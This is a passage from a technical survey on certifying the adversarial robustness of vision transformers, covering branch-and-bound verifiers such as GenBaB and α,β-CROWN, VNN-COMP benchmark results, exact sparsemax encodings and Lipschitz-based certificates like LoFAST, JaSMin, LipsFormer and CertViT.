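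After choosing a split, GenBaB computes a proper bound for both cases. It narrows the range of z and runs a new backward pass. The pass ends with a linear function of the pixels, but the minimum of that function over the whole region may lie at an image that belongs to the other case. Suppose z = x1 − x2 for the same x1 and x2, so that z runs from −0.1 to 0.3, and the current case covers z ≥ 0. If the pass ends with

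m ≥ 0.02 + x1 − x2,

the minimum over the whole region is −0.08. It occurs where z = −0.1, which this case excludes.

β-CROWN corrects this with a Lagrange multiplier β ≥ 0. Within the case, z is never negative, so m ≥ m − βz, and any lower bound on m − βz is also a lower bound on m. With β = 1, the terms in x1 and x2 cancel, and the bound becomes 0.02. The verifier tunes the multipliers together with the slopes of its lines.

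To bound each case faster, GenBaB updates only the ranges of the quantities it has split. It keeps all other ranges from the initial run, even where the split would allow narrower ones, so some ranges in the later layers are wider than necessary.

### Results on small vision transformers

Shi and colleagues tested GenBaB on four vision transformers for CIFAR-10, with one or two layers and three or six heads. They trained the models adversarially at ε = 1/255, the same radius as in the tests, because ordinarily trained networks are so vulnerable that proofs succeed only at much smaller radii.

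After filtering out the images that plain CROWN could certify and those on which PGD succeeded, they kept at most 100 per network and gave each a limit of 300 seconds. The number of remaining images is a ceiling on what any method could certify:

| Layers, heads | Images after filtering | DeepT | α,β-CROWN without splitting | Splitting ReLUs only | GenBaB |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1, 3 | 67 | 0 | 1 | 47 | 49 |
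| 1, 6 | 92 | 1 | 3 | 70 | 72 |
| 2, 3 | 72 | 0 | 11 | 63 | 65 |
| 2, 6 | 69 | 1 | 7 | 55 | 56 |

GenBaB certified 242 of the 300 images, compared with 22 for tuned linear bounds alone and 2 for DeepT. The other 58 remain undecided. Some of them may have counterexamples that PGD missed, so even a perfect verifier might not certify all 300.

Splitting only ReLUs certified 235 images, and splitting inside attention as well added seven more. For these networks, then, splitting in the feed-forward blocks could remove nearly all the slack that had to be removed. Shi and colleagues tried two rules for choosing which ReLUs to split, and both gave the same counts.

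Attention may still cause considerable slack in general. A split makes a ReLU exactly linear but only narrows the gap for a product or an exponential, so the same number of splits removes more slack from ReLUs. The radius was also very small, and the slack in products grows quickly as ranges widen, so attention should matter more at larger radii. The 58 undecided images may also be the ones where attention is the problem.

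Another test by Shi and colleagues points the same way. They ran GenBaB on the three MNIST networks with a single self-attention layer that Wei and colleagues had used for their curved softmax bounds. The radius was 0.02, and there was no filtering. The table shows shares of the same 500 test images:

| Network | Curved softmax bounds | α,β-CROWN without splitting | GenBaB | Withstood PGD |
|---|---|---|---|---|
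| Smallest | 81.2% | 88.8% | 90.0% | 92.6% |
| Middle | 71.6% | 77.6% | 91.0% | 95.8% |
| Largest | 41.2% | 35.2% | 46.4% | 96.4% |

On the two smaller networks, GenBaB certified nearly all the images that withstood the attack. On the largest, half of all test images withstood the attack but were not certified. Curved softmax bounds certified more images there than tuned linear bounds, which suggests that the softmax causes much of the looseness. Splitting works with any linear relaxation, so a verifier could combine it with tighter softmax bounds. Branch-and-bound also performed poorly on the small attention blocks used to test Vertex-CROWN.

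For radii above 1/255 on CIFAR-10, Shi and colleagues tested only networks without attention. The counts below are for networks with four layers of 100 units:

| Activation | 2/255, no splitting | 2/255, GenBaB | 8/255, no splitting | 8/255, GenBaB |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sigmoid | 33 | 56 | 16 | 37 |
| Tanh | 15 | 26 | 11 | 19 |
| Sine | 11 | 65 | 2 | 22 |
| GELU | 39 | 65 | 34 | 35 |

Splitting added fewer certificates at the larger radius for every activation, and only one for GELU. The original vision transformer uses GELU, whereas the four transformers above use ReLU. A transformer with GELU would lose the easy splits that produced most of the certificates for those four ReLU transformers.

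### α,β-CROWN as a complete system

GenBaB is one part of α,β-CROWN, a verifier that also includes CROWN, α-CROWN and β-CROWN. The verifier can add cutting planes, which are inequalities that hold for every real input but exclude some combinations of values that the relaxation allows. For small networks, it can pass the whole problem to a mixed-integer solver, which handles yes-or-no choices exactly.

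The developers keep extending the system. *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)* (Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues, 2025) reports that they added a method that discards the parts of a case already proved. In the remaining parts, it narrows the intermediate ranges, which GenBaB leaves unchanged. The method more than halved the running time on networks that certify the stability of a controller.

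### The vision transformer benchmark

In 2023, the same team proposed the vision transformer benchmark vit_2023 for VNN-COMP, the annual verification competition. Brix, Bak and colleagues (2023) report in *The Fourth International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2023)* that seven teams took part that year, on ten scored and four unscored benchmarks. The organisers run all tools on rented machines of equal cost. Brix, Bak and colleagues (2024) add in *The 5th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2024)* that teams must fix their tools' settings before they see the final test cases, which limits tuning to particular images.

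By 2026, the competition had 24 benchmarks in its main track. The two transformers in vit_2023 have between 68,000 and 76,000 parameters, about a thousandth of the size of ViT-Base:

| | Two-layer network | Three-layer network |
|---|---|---|
| Heads per layer | 3 | 3 |
| Patch size | 16 × 16 pixels | 8 × 8 pixels |
| Radius in training | 2/255 | 1/255 |
| Accuracy on unperturbed images | 59.78% | 62.21% |

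The team trained both networks adversarially. For the three-layer network, they also added a small penalty based on interval bounds, which encourages weights that are easier to verify. This network uses smaller patches, so it has 16 patch tokens instead of 4 and many more attention scores to bound.

The test radius is 1/255, and each image has a limit of 100 seconds. The filtering is stricter than in the GenBaB experiments, with PGD running from 1,000 starting points for 100 steps each. Ladner and colleagues list these results for the 200 remaining images in 2026:

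| Tool | Proved | Refuted | Undecided | Overall place |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ACT | 200 | 0 | 0 | 10 |
| α,β-CROWN | 123 | 0 | 77 | 1 |
| Vibecheck | 111 | 0 | 89 | 2 |
| PyRAT | 70 | 0 | 130 | 3 |
| NeuralSAT | 63 | 0 | 137 | 4 |
| n2v | 20 | 0 | 180 | 8 |

ACT, a tool from the University of New South Wales, reported a proof for every image, which is surprising given its other results. On residual networks for CIFAR-100, a dataset with 100 classes, ACT proved 35 cases and α,β-CROWN proved 127. ACT also received penalties for ten incorrect results on other benchmarks. The vision transformer benchmark can hardly expose such errors because the filtering removes most images with a counterexample, so a tool that always answered "proved" would probably score full marks. Ladner and colleagues warn that the benchmark may not reveal unsound verifiers, but they don't comment on ACT's score. Until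 someone checks ACT's proofs independently, the 123 images certified by α,β-CROWN are a safer measure of what verifiers can do.

That is 61.5% of the images, compared with 81% in the GenBaB experiments. The competition allowed a third of the time and used different networks and a different filter, so the lower figure doesn't mean the verifier got worse.

α,β-CROWN, which had won in each of the three previous years, came first in the overall ranking for 2026 with 2,344 of a possible 2,400 points, followed by Vibecheck with 2,279, PyRAT with 1,814 and NeuralSAT with 1,726. A tool's score on a benchmark is its share of the best tool's points, so ACT's 200 proofs lowered the scores of all the other tools on vit_2023. Leaving ACT out would raise those scores without changing the order of the other tools.

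Vibecheck, which was new in 2026, combines bound propagation, zonotopes and branch-and-bound. Doug Wehbe and Stanley Bak of Stony Brook University created it in two months with Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent. It proved only 12 fewer vision transformer cases than α,β-CROWN.

### Exact answers for sparsemax attention

Branch-and-bound with linear bounds never represents the exponential in the softmax exactly. *Are Transformers More Robust?* (Liao, Cheng and colleagues, 2022) changes the network to avoid the exponential, replacing the softmax with sparsemax, a piecewise linear function that also turns scores into nonnegative weights that sum to one.

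Sparsemax subtracts a threshold from every score and replaces negative results with zero, with the threshold chosen so that the weights sum to one. For the scores 0.8, 0.4 and −0.5, the threshold is 0.1 and the weights are 0.7, 0.3 and 0. Softmax would give the third token a weight of about 0.14. As long as the set of tokens with positive weights stays the same, each weight is a linear function of the scores.

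A mixed-integer solver can represent this exactly with binary variables, which must be 0 or 1:

1. One set of binary variables sorts the scores, by assigning each score to a position.
2. Another set marks how many of the sorted scores lie above the threshold. With û_1 as the highest score, the k-th score counts if 1 + k·û_k is greater than the sum of the first k scores.
3. Further constraints compute the threshold and the weights.

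Attention still multiplies queries by keys and attention weights by values, so some constraints are quadratic and the problem becomes a mixed-integer quadratically constrained program. Liao and colleagues use the solver to find the closest input that the network misclassifies. If the solver finishes, the distance to that input is the exact certified radius, and there is no gap between certificate and attack beyond the solver's numerical tolerance.

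The plain encoding is slow, so Liao and colleagues added two shortcuts. They tighten the range of each weight using the fact that it is lowest when its own score is at its minimum and all other scores are at their maximum. This usually narrowed the range from the full interval [0, 1] to a width of about 0.1. They also search outwards in steps, starting with the smallest perturbations. If a step contains no misclassified input, the search moves on to the next, and if time runs out, the distance already covered is still a certified radius.

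With both shortcuts, the average time on five samples fell from 2,367 to 223 seconds. The best step size varied between samples, and one case still reached the one-hour limit with the smallest steps.

The network warned of lane departures and was not a vision transformer. Its input was ten time steps with 14 measurements each, such as speed and distance to the lane centre. The transformer had one layer and two heads with queries of length four, and its layer normalisation did not divide by the standard deviation. The sparsemax version was 98.3% accurate, compared with 98.0% for the softmax version. Even though only the last time step could change, the encoding needed about 2,500 binary variables and 700 quadratic constraints.

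When a solver gives exact answers, a difference between two architectures can't be due to one being harder to verify. Liao and colleagues compared the transformer with a network of similar size that used a feed-forward block instead of attention, for perturbations with an ℓ1 norm of up to 0.03. On 60 inputs that both networks classified correctly, the transformer tolerated a larger perturbation in 26 cases and the feed-forward network in 32, with two ties. For some inputs the solver ran out of time on the transformer and gave only a lower bound, but that bound was always higher than the feed-forward network's result.

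They then trained five networks of each kind and tested each on 20 inputs. At a radius of 0.01, the feed-forward networks were robust in all 100 cases and the transformers in 69. In the other 31, the smallest successful perturbation averaged 0.0041. The transformers were more accurate but less robust on this task, although the result may not carry over to images or larger networks.

The sorting step makes the method hard to scale. Sorting one row of n scores takes n² binary variables, and each head has n rows. With ten tokens, that is 1,000 variables per head. A vision transformer with 197 tokens would need about 7.6 million per head in every layer, not counting the products.

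## Certifying with a local Lipschitz bound

Exact solvers and branch-and-bound can take minutes or hours for a single input. A much faster certificate needs only the margin and a Lipschitz constant, the largest factor by which a function can stretch the distance between two inputs. If a network's constant is small, a small change to the image can change the class scores only slightly.

### From a Lipschitz constant to a certified radius

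Suppose the map from image to class scores has Lipschitz constant L in the ℓ2 norm. If the image moves by at most ε, the vector of class scores moves by at most Lε. The lead of the correct class over a rival is the difference between two entries of that vector. For a given length of movement, the lead shrinks most when the correct score falls and the rival's score rises by the same amount, Lε/√2 each. The lead then shrinks by √2·Lε, so the prediction is safe for every

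ε < margin / (√2·L).

With a margin of 2 and L = 10, the certified radius is about 0.14. Within that radius the score vector can move by at most 1.41, which is just enough for the correct score to fall by 1 and the rival score to rise by 1. On a CIFAR-10 image, the largest ℓ∞ box inside this ℓ2 ball lets each colour value change by only about two thirds of a brightness step.

The formula can be nearly exact. For the two-feature linear classifier in the first section, L is 2.62 and the formula gives a radius of 0.108, compared with an exact ℓ2 radius of 0.111. For a deep network, it is hard to prove a small enough value of L.

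### Why the bound grows with depth

Each layer of a feed-forward or convolutional network feeds into the next, so the network's Lipschitz constant is at most the product of its layers' constants (Kim, Papamakarios and Mnih, 2020, *The Lipschitz Constant of Self-Attention*). The constant of a linear map is its largest singular value, and that of ReLU is 1. A residual connection raises a block's constant by at most 1 (Luo, McDermott and O'Riordan, 2026, *Lipschitz Continuity in Deep Learning*).

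A vision transformer with 12 layers has 24 residual connections. If every block has a constant of 0.1 and the first and last maps do not increase distances, the bound on L is 1.1^24, or about 9.8. A margin of 2 then gives a radius of 0.14. If every block has a constant of 0.5, the bound is about 17,000 and the radius for the same margin is less than 0.0001.

The product usually overestimates L because one layer may shrink the direction that the previous layer stretches most. A residual block that computes x − 0.5x halves every distance, but the rule gives it a constant of 1.5. *How Smooth Is Attention?* (2023) notes that the known bounds for feed-forward networks appear to be much larger than the true constants, which are NP-hard to compute.

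### Why attention has no global constant

Kim and colleagues prove that the stretch factor of dot-product attention has no upper limit in any ℓp norm. Their argument is easiest to follow when each token is a single number and its query, key and value all equal that number. The score of token i for token j is then x_i·x_j, and the output is a weighted average of the tokens.

Let the first token be 0. All the scores in its row are 0, so every token gets the same weight and the output is the plain mean. Now raise the first token slightly. The score of token j changes in proportion to x_j, so weight moves from tokens with low values to tokens with high values. If the tokens are far apart, the weight moves faster, and each shift of weight also changes the average more. With N tokens, the derivative of the first output with respect to the first token is

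variance of the tokens + 1/N.

For the three tokens 0, t and −t, this derivative equals (2t² + 1)/3, which is 1 for t = 1, 67 for t = 10 and 6,667 for t = 100. With t = 10, moving the first token from 0 to 0.1 moves its output from 0 to 5.8. Since t can be arbitrarily large, no single constant bounds the derivative for all inputs. Kim and colleagues show that adding bias terms to the queries and keys doesn't help.

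The proof requires tokens of unlimited size, but pixel values are bounded. On a bounded set, attention has a finite Lipschitz constant that depends on the size of the set. Layer normalisation limits the size of the tokens, but dividing by the standard deviation can greatly increase the distance between two inputs.

*Revisiting Certified Defense with Differential Privacy on Vision Transformers* (2026) tests a defence that adds noise inside the network. Its proof requires a bound on how far an input perturbation can move the values before the noise is added. When the noise was added after the first attention block, accuracy on SVHN, a dataset of photographed house numbers, stayed at its noise-free level however strong the noise was. But the defence certified nothing, because it had no such bound for the attention block.

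One solution is to replace dot-product attention, which the next section covers. The other is to keep it and bound how much its output can change near a given image.

### The softmax's own Lipschitz constant

Unlike the full attention operation, the softmax has a global constant. If p is a row of attention weights, the derivative of the softmax is the matrix

M(p) = diag(p) − p·pᵀ.

The softmax Jacobian has diagonal entries p_i(1 − p_i) and off-diagonal entries −p_i·p_j. The absolute values in row i sum to 2p_i(1 − p_i), which is at most ½, so the softmax at least halves distances in the ℓ∞ norm. Because the matrix is symmetric, the same holds in the ℓ1 norm, and a standard inequality extends the result to all ℓp norms in between.

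*Softmax is 1/2-Lipschitz* (Nair, 2025) proves that softmax has a Lipschitz constant of 1/2 and that no smaller constant works. For ten scores, two equal to 0 and the rest to −20, a small change in the worst direction changes the output by 0.49999995 times as much. Many earlier papers used a constant of 1, which is valid but twice as large as necessary.

### LoFAST

*Fine-grained Local Sensitivity Analysis of Standard Dot-Product Self-Attention* (Havens, Araujo and colleagues, 2024) introduces LoFAST, a local bound on how far a block's output can move from its value on the unperturbed input. A local Lipschitz constant has to cover every pair of inputs in the region, which is more than a certificate needs. If the class scores can move by at most δ from their original values, a margin above √2·δ is enough to certify the prediction.

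Let the rows of X be the unperturbed tokens and X′ = X + D the perturbed ones, with D no longer than ε. For head h, let P_h be the matrix of attention weights and V_h the product of the value and output matrices. An attention block with its residual connection computes

F(X) = X + Σ_h P_h(X)·X·V_h.

The change in the output has two parts:

F(X′) − F(X) = [D + Σ_h P_h(X)·D·V_h] + Σ_h [P_h(X′) − P_h(X)]·X′·V_h.

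The first part keeps the original attention weights and is linear in D. Its maximum length is exactly ζ(X)·ε, where ζ(X) is the largest singular value of that linear map. Computing this value for the whole sum accounts for any cancellation between the residual connection and the heads, whereas the rule of adding 1 does not.

The second part comes from the change in the weights. Writing B_h for the product of the query matrix and the transposed key matrix, the scores change by

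(D·B_h·Xᵀ + X·B_h·Dᵀ + D·B_h·Dᵀ) / √d.

LoFAST bounds each term, assumes that the softmax has constant 1, and multiplies by a bound on X′·V_h. The faster of its two versions gives

Σ_h (ε/√d) · (‖B_h·Xᵀ‖ + ‖X·B_h‖ + ε‖B_h‖) · (‖X·V_h‖ + ε‖V_h‖),

where ‖·‖ is the largest singular value. With Nair's constant, this whole expression could be halved. For small ε it grows with the square of the size of X, as the derivative did in the three-token example.

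The sum of the two parts bounds the change in the layer's output for every input within ε of X, so it can serve as the ε for the next layer. Repeating this for each layer bounds the change in the class scores.

For a single attention layer, the bound can be very tight. At ε = 0.1, Havens and colleagues found a perturbation that moved the output by 0.286, and LoFAST proved that no perturbation moves it by more than 0.294. An earlier local Lipschitz bound, from the training method SpecFormer, gave 197 for the same layer. The formula for the SpecFormer bound, which Luo and colleagues reproduce, contains the factor N(N + 1) for N tokens.

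### Certified results on CIFAR-10 and SVHN

Havens and colleagues certified networks that use standard dot-product attention but otherwise differ from ordinary vision transformers. The networks replace layer normalisation with a step that shrinks any token exceeding a fixed length, which never increases distances. A further step of this kind before each attention head keeps X small. The patch embedding and feed-forward blocks have Lipschitz constants of at most 1, and the value and output matrices have singular values of at most 0.25, 0.5 or 0.75. Havens and colleagues found these restrictions crucial, so the certificates do not apply to ordinary vision transformers.

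They compared LoFAST with α,β-CROWN on 1,000 CIFAR-10 images, using small networks with 128 numbers per token. The table shows certified accuracy for ℓ2 perturbations and the average time per image:

| Layers | LoFAST, ε = 0.02 | LoFAST, ε = 0.05 | LoFAST, ε = 0.1 | α,β-CROWN, ε = 0.02 | α,β-CROWN, ε = 0.05 | Seconds, LoFAST | Seconds, α,β-CROWN |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 29.1% | 16.0% | 3.0% | 41.2% | 14.1% | 0.055 | 6.7 |
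| 4 | 28.9% | 11.9% | 0.8% | 42.9% | failed | 0.077 | 13.3 |
| 5 | 27.6% | 8.3% | 0.0% | 44.7% | failed | 0.094 | 20.4 |

LoFAST was 120 to 220 times faster than α,β-CROWN but certified far fewer images at the smallest radius. At that radius, LoFAST's certified accuracy fell slightly with depth, while α,β-CROWN's rose. LoFAST's accuracy therefore fell because its bound became looser with each layer, not because the deeper networks were less robust.

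At larger radii, α,β-CROWN often failed because numbers in its calculation became too large for the software. It also ran out of memory on networks with six or more layers. LoFAST's advantage in these cases may be partly due to these technical limits.

The two methods work well together. Havens and colleagues ran LoFAST first on a three-layer network and passed only the unproved images to α,β-CROWN:

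| Dataset | ε | Certified accuracy, α,β-CROWN | Certified accuracy, both | Seconds, α,β-CROWN | Seconds, both |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 0.02 | 41.99% | 41.99% | 4.33 | 1.71 |
| CIFAR-10 | 0.05 | 14.35% | 20.03% | 6.06 | 4.17 |
| SVHN | 0.02 | 43.73% | 43.73% | 5.68 | 1.44 |
| SVHN | 0.05 | 27.45% | 29.51% | 8.60 | 3.64 |

At ε = 0.02, LoFAST saved time but certified no image that α,β-CROWN had missed. At ε = 0.05, it added 5.7 percentage points on CIFAR-10 and 2.1 on SVHN.

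LoFAST alone also produced certificates for larger networks on the full CIFAR-10 and SVHN test sets. The networks had 384 numbers per token, three or six layers, and four or eight heads. Limiting the singular values to 0.25 gave the smallest bounds but reduced accuracy on unperturbed images.

All these radii are small. If pixel values run from 0 to 1, an ℓ2 radius of 0.02 allows a change of about five brightness steps in one colour value, or less than a tenth of a step in each of the 3,072 values at once. *Lipschitz Thinking* (2026), a survey of networks designed for certification, reports no known transformer certified at radii comparable to those for convolutional networks.

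### A bound that depends on the attention weights

LoFAST applies the same softmax constant to every row of attention weights. Yudin, Kudriashov and colleagues (2025), in *Pay Attention to Attention Distribution*, use the actual weights instead. They bound the derivative of one attention head at an input X by

‖W_V‖ · (‖P‖ + 2‖X‖²·‖A‖·max_i ‖M(P_i)‖),

where W_V is the value matrix, A is the product of the query and transposed key matrices divided by √d, and P_i is row i of the attention weights. As in LoFAST, the first term covers changes in the values and the second covers changes in the weights.

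The new factor is ‖M(P_i)‖, the largest stretch of the softmax at those weights in the ℓ2 norm. If p_1 and p_2 are the two largest weights in a row, Yudin and colleagues prove that this factor is at most

p_1·(1 − p_1 + p_2).

The weights in the first section were 0.65 on one token and about 0.09 on each of four others. For these weights, the formula gives 0.28, which is the exact value. On a large vision transformer with photographs from the ImageNet dataset, the formula's result exceeded the true value by 3.5% on average.

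How attention affects sensitivity depends on the norm. Emadi (2026), in *Exact Attention Sensitivity and the Geometry of Transformer Stability*, allows every score to change by up to a small amount r and adds up the absolute changes in the weights. The largest possible total is θ·r to first order, where θ is 4 times the maximum of q(1 − q) and q is the combined weight of any group of tokens. These are the two measures for some typical rows:

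| Attention weights | ℓ2 stretch, ‖M(p)‖ | θ |
|---|---|---|
| 0.99 on one token, 0.01 on another | 0.02 | 0.04 |
| Half on each of two tokens | 0.5 | 1 |
| Equal on 10 tokens | 0.1 | 1 |
| Equal on 196 tokens | 0.005 | 1 |

Concentrated attention makes both measures small, but evenly spread attention makes only the ℓ2 stretch small, because an ℓ2 limit on the total change means the 196 scores cannot all change much. Emadi found that θ stayed close to 1 throughout training in transformers with 774 million parameters, so their attention did not generally concentrate on single tokens.

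Yudin and colleagues' bound also contains ‖P‖, which is 1 if every row is evenly spread. If all 196 tokens attend to the same token, ‖P‖ is 14, because changing that token changes every output. Concentrated attention therefore makes the whole bound small only if different tokens attend to different places. Because the formula uses the worst row, a single token that divides its attention equally between two others can make the second term large.

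In the worst case, Yudin and colleagues' bound grows faster with the number of tokens N than the one in *How Smooth Is Attention?*, which grows with √N on any bounded set. But in tests on 5,000 ImageNet images, theirs was tighter because the softmax factor was usually small.

### JaSMin and the step from a point to a region

Yudin and colleagues turned their formula into a training penalty called JaSMin. For every head in every layer, it adds to the training loss the logarithm of the largest value of p_1·(1 − p_1 + p_2) over all rows. This pushes the largest attention weight in each row to be either small or close to 1. For example, if the expression is at most 0.1, the largest weight must be below 0.12 or above 0.88. A second version favours attention spread evenly over at least k tokens.

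JaSMin has not produced certificates. Yudin and colleagues measured accuracy under attack and the size of the network's derivative at each test image. JaSMin reduced the derivative considerably, but a small derivative at one image doesn't guarantee a small derivative elsewhere in the perturbation region.

When the first of two tokens leads by a score of 4, its attention weight is 0.982, and the derivative of that weight with respect to the lead is only 0.018. Losing the whole lead reduces the weight to 0.5, a drop of 0.48, whereas a constant derivative would give a drop of only 0.07. The actual drop is larger because the softmax becomes much steeper as the lead shrinks. Judged by its local derivative, attention therefore looks safest when it is most concentrated, which is also when the derivative can rise most.

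Yudin and colleagues point out that, by continuity, a similar bound holds in some neighbourhood of the image, but they do not say how large that neighbourhood is. A certificate would need a bound on every factor over the whole region. The softmax factor is never more than ½, ‖P‖ is never more than √N, and ‖X‖ grows by at most ε. Substituting these limits gives a valid local Lipschitz constant for the head:

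‖W_V‖ · (√N + (‖X‖ + ε)²·‖A‖).

This bound no longer depends on the attention weights, so it loses the advantage of the original formula. Bounding the weights from their score intervals could preserve part of that advantage.

The measured gains under attack were modest. The table shows accuracy on CIFAR-100 for a vision transformer of the ViT-Base design, with ℓ∞ perturbations of 2/255:

| Training | Unperturbed images | PGD, 4 steps | AutoAttack, 10 steps |
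|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 91.05% | 27.47% | 2.10% |
| JaSMin, first version | 88.83% | 32.58% | 3.62% |
| JaSMin, second version, k = 10 | 91.08% | 30.29% | 2.45% |

On Imagenette, a ten-class subset of ImageNet, the second version with k = 70 raised accuracy under AutoAttack from 6.86% to 11.95% and lowered accuracy on unperturbed images from 98.00% to 96.37%. These attacks were short, so longer ones might succeed on more images. Even a perfect verifier could certify at most 3.62% of the CIFAR-100 test images for these JaSMin networks at this radius.

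## Transformers built to have a bounded Lipschitz constant

A local bound such as LoFAST's has to be recomputed for every image. A known global Lipschitz constant applies to every image, so a certificate then needs only the margin from a single run of the network. Standard dot-product attention has no global Lipschitz constant, so several groups have replaced it, along with other parts of the transformer. Some did this to get certificates and others to make training more stable, but a bound that stabilizes training can be far too large to certify anything.

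### Scoring tokens by distance

Kim and colleagues designed a replacement for the dot product that gives attention a global constant. Their L2 attention scores two tokens by the distance between query and key:

s_ij = −‖q_i − k_j‖² / √d.

The score is 0 when query and key coincide and falls as they move apart. The softmax works as before.

In the earlier example with the tokens 0, t and −t, the derivative of the first output with respect to the first token grows to 6,667 at t = 100 with dot-product attention. With L2 attention, this derivative is 1.42 at t = 1 and 1.00 at t = 10 and t = 100, and it never exceeds 1.65. Distant tokens still have very different values, but their weights shrink so fast with distance that they hardly affect the output.

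To guarantee a finite constant, each head uses the same matrix for queries and keys, so the distance between a token's query and its own key is zero. Suppose instead that the query is twice the token and the key is the token itself. For the tokens 10, 15 and 25, the first query is 20, halfway between the keys 15 and 25, and the output is 20. Moving the first token to 10.1 shifts nearly all the weight to the third token and raises the output to 24.8. Scaling up all the tokens makes this jump steeper, without limit.

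For N tokens, Kim and colleagues prove that the ℓ2 Lipschitz constant of a whole attention block is at most

√(N/d) · (4w + 1) · C,

where w solves w·exp(w + 1) = N − 1, and C combines the largest singular values of the block's weight matrices. Since w grows slightly more slowly than log N, the bound grows roughly with √N·log N. In the ℓ∞ norm it grows only with log N. For heads with d = 64, these are the factors that multiply the weight norms:

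| Image and patch size | Tokens | ℓ2 factor | ℓ∞ factor |
|---|---|---|---|
| 32 × 32, patches of 16 × 16 | 5 | 1.1 | 3.0 |
| 32 × 32, patches of 4 × 4 | 65 | 10 | 9.4 |
| 224 × 224, patches of 16 × 16 | 197 | 24 | 13 |
| 224 × 224, patches of 8 × 8 | 785 | 63 | 17 |

An attention block with 197 tokens and C = 1 therefore has an ℓ2 bound of 24, or 25 with its residual connection. Twelve consecutive blocks have a bound above 10^16. The ℓ∞ bound grows more slowly, with log N. Kim and colleagues found numerical evidence that it is asymptotically tight, so the true constant seems to grow at that rate too. They used L2 attention to build invertible networks for text, which require each block's constant to stay below 1. They did not certify any predictions.

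### Cosine attention, centring and weighted residuals

*LipsFormer* (2023) replaces every part of a vision transformer that lacks a finite or reasonably small Lipschitz constant. It replaces dot-product attention with cosine attention, which divides queries and keys by their lengths before multiplying them. This keeps every score within a fixed range, however large the tokens are. The values must be bounded too, because even a small change in the attention weights changes the output a lot if the values are far enough apart.

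Dividing by length can move nearby queries far apart. Two very short queries that point in opposite directions start close together but end up a distance of 2 apart. A small positive constant in the divisor limits this effect. Newhouse, Hess and colleagues (2025) point out in *Training Transformers with Enforced Lipschitz Bounds* that LipsFormer's official code sets this constant to zero, which may make a finite bound impossible.

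Layer normalisation has the same weakness, since it divides by a standard deviation that can be tiny. It turns a token with the entries 0.01 and −0.01 into roughly 1 and −1. Swapping the two entries moves the input by 0.028 and the output by 2.8, which is 100 times as far. LipsFormer instead uses CenterNorm, which subtracts the mean and applies a learned scale and shift. Subtracting the mean never increases a distance, so only the learned scale affects the constant.

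The residual connections still multiply the bound at every block. If each of 24 blocks has a constant of 1, ordinary residual connections give a bound of 2^24, or almost 17 million. LipsFormer multiplies each block's output by a small weight before adding it to the block's input. With a weight of 1/24, the bound falls to about 2.7. Newhouse and colleagues instead take a weighted average of the block's input and output, so the bound stays at 1 if every block has a constant of at most 1.

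LipsFormer was designed to make training stable. Its version of Swin-Tiny, a vision transformer that computes attention within small windows of the image, reached 82.7% accuracy on ImageNet without the usual warm-up period of low learning rates. *LIPSHIFT* (Menon, Franco and Günnemann, 2025) notes that the LipsFormer paper reports neither an estimate of the network's Lipschitz constant nor a robust accuracy. LipsFormer also leaves the weight matrices unconstrained during training, so the Lipschitz constant can grow as the weights grow.

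### Enforcing a bound throughout training

Newhouse and colleagues constrain the weights after every training step. One of their methods, spectral normalisation, scales down a whole matrix whenever its largest singular value exceeds a limit. Another, the spectral soft cap, mainly reduces the singular values that are too large and barely changes the small ones. It works with Muon, an optimiser whose updates have a known maximum size, so the cap can be just strong enough to undo any growth.

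One design keeps dot-product attention but divides the scores by d instead of √d, which gives attention a Lipschitz constant of 1 as long as no token's norm exceeds 1. It also removes layer normalisation and rescales GELU, because the ordinary GELU has a constant of about 1.13.

The largest tests used language models with 145 million parameters, which predict the next token of internet text:

| Model | Limit on singular values | Lipschitz bound | Accuracy |
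|---|---|---|---|
| Unconstrained baseline | none | none | 39.4% |
| LipsFormer design | none | 10^130 | 30.1% |
| Newhouse and colleagues | 1 | 10 | 21.2% |
| Newhouse and colleagues | 8 | 10^110 | 36.5% |
| Newhouse and colleagues | 16 | 10^264 | 39.5% |

The last model also trained on four times as much text as the baseline. A bound of 10^264 cannot certify any useful radius, but the constraints stabilised training, since the same design diverged without them. The largest internal value on a batch of 393,000 tokens was 160, compared with 148,480 for the baseline. This suggests that the network operates far from the worst case the bound allows.

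A much smaller transformer, with three layers and a Lipschitz bound below 2, reached 60% accuracy on Shakespeare's text. On images, Newhouse and colleagues tested only feed-forward networks. Two of these had the same 45% accuracy on CIFAR-10 but bounds of 15.2 and 7,619. The network with the lower bound lost accuracy more slowly under attack.

### CertViT: lowering the bound of pretrained networks

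Certification is the explicit aim of Gupta and Verma (2023), in *CertViT*. They start from a pretrained vision transformer, replace its dot-product attention with L2 attention and retrain the attention layers while the rest of the encoder stays fixed. On ImageNet this costs between 0.1 and 1.7 percentage points of accuracy. The bound at this stage is astronomical, so they lower it in two alternating steps:

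1. Move every weight towards zero by a fixed amount, setting the smallest weights to exactly zero.
2. Adjust the weights so that each layer's outputs on training images stay close to the original ones.

Each layer can go through this procedure separately. A final round of training then recovers some of the lost accuracy.

Gupta and Verma compute a global ℓ2 Lipschitz bound by combining the constants of the layers. The bound applies to the network with L2 attention, so it doesn't certify the original network with dot-product attention.

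The table gives their results for vision transformers. The bounds are those before and after the two-step procedure:

| Dataset and model | ℓ2 radius | Clean accuracy | Accuracy under PGD | Certified accuracy | Bound before | Bound after |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 1.58 | 97.8% | 64.2% | 54.5% | 10^13 | 1.2 |
| CIFAR-10 | 36/255 | 75.1% | 42.7% | 33.1% | 10^17 | 9.1 |
| CIFAR-100 | 36/255 | 46.2% | 21.6% | 9.1% | 10^15 | 12.1 |
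| Tiny ImageNet | 36/255 | 36.3% | 13.1% | 2.3% | 10^28 | 13.2 |
| ImageNet, ViT-T/16 | 36/255 | 57.9% | 32.4% | 21.7% | 10^27 | 10.9 |
| ImageNet, DeiT-T | 36/255 | 67.2% | 31.6% | 17.3% | 10^28 | 13.6 |

An ℓ2 radius of 36/255, or about 0.14, lets one colour value change by 36 brightness steps if all the others stay the same.

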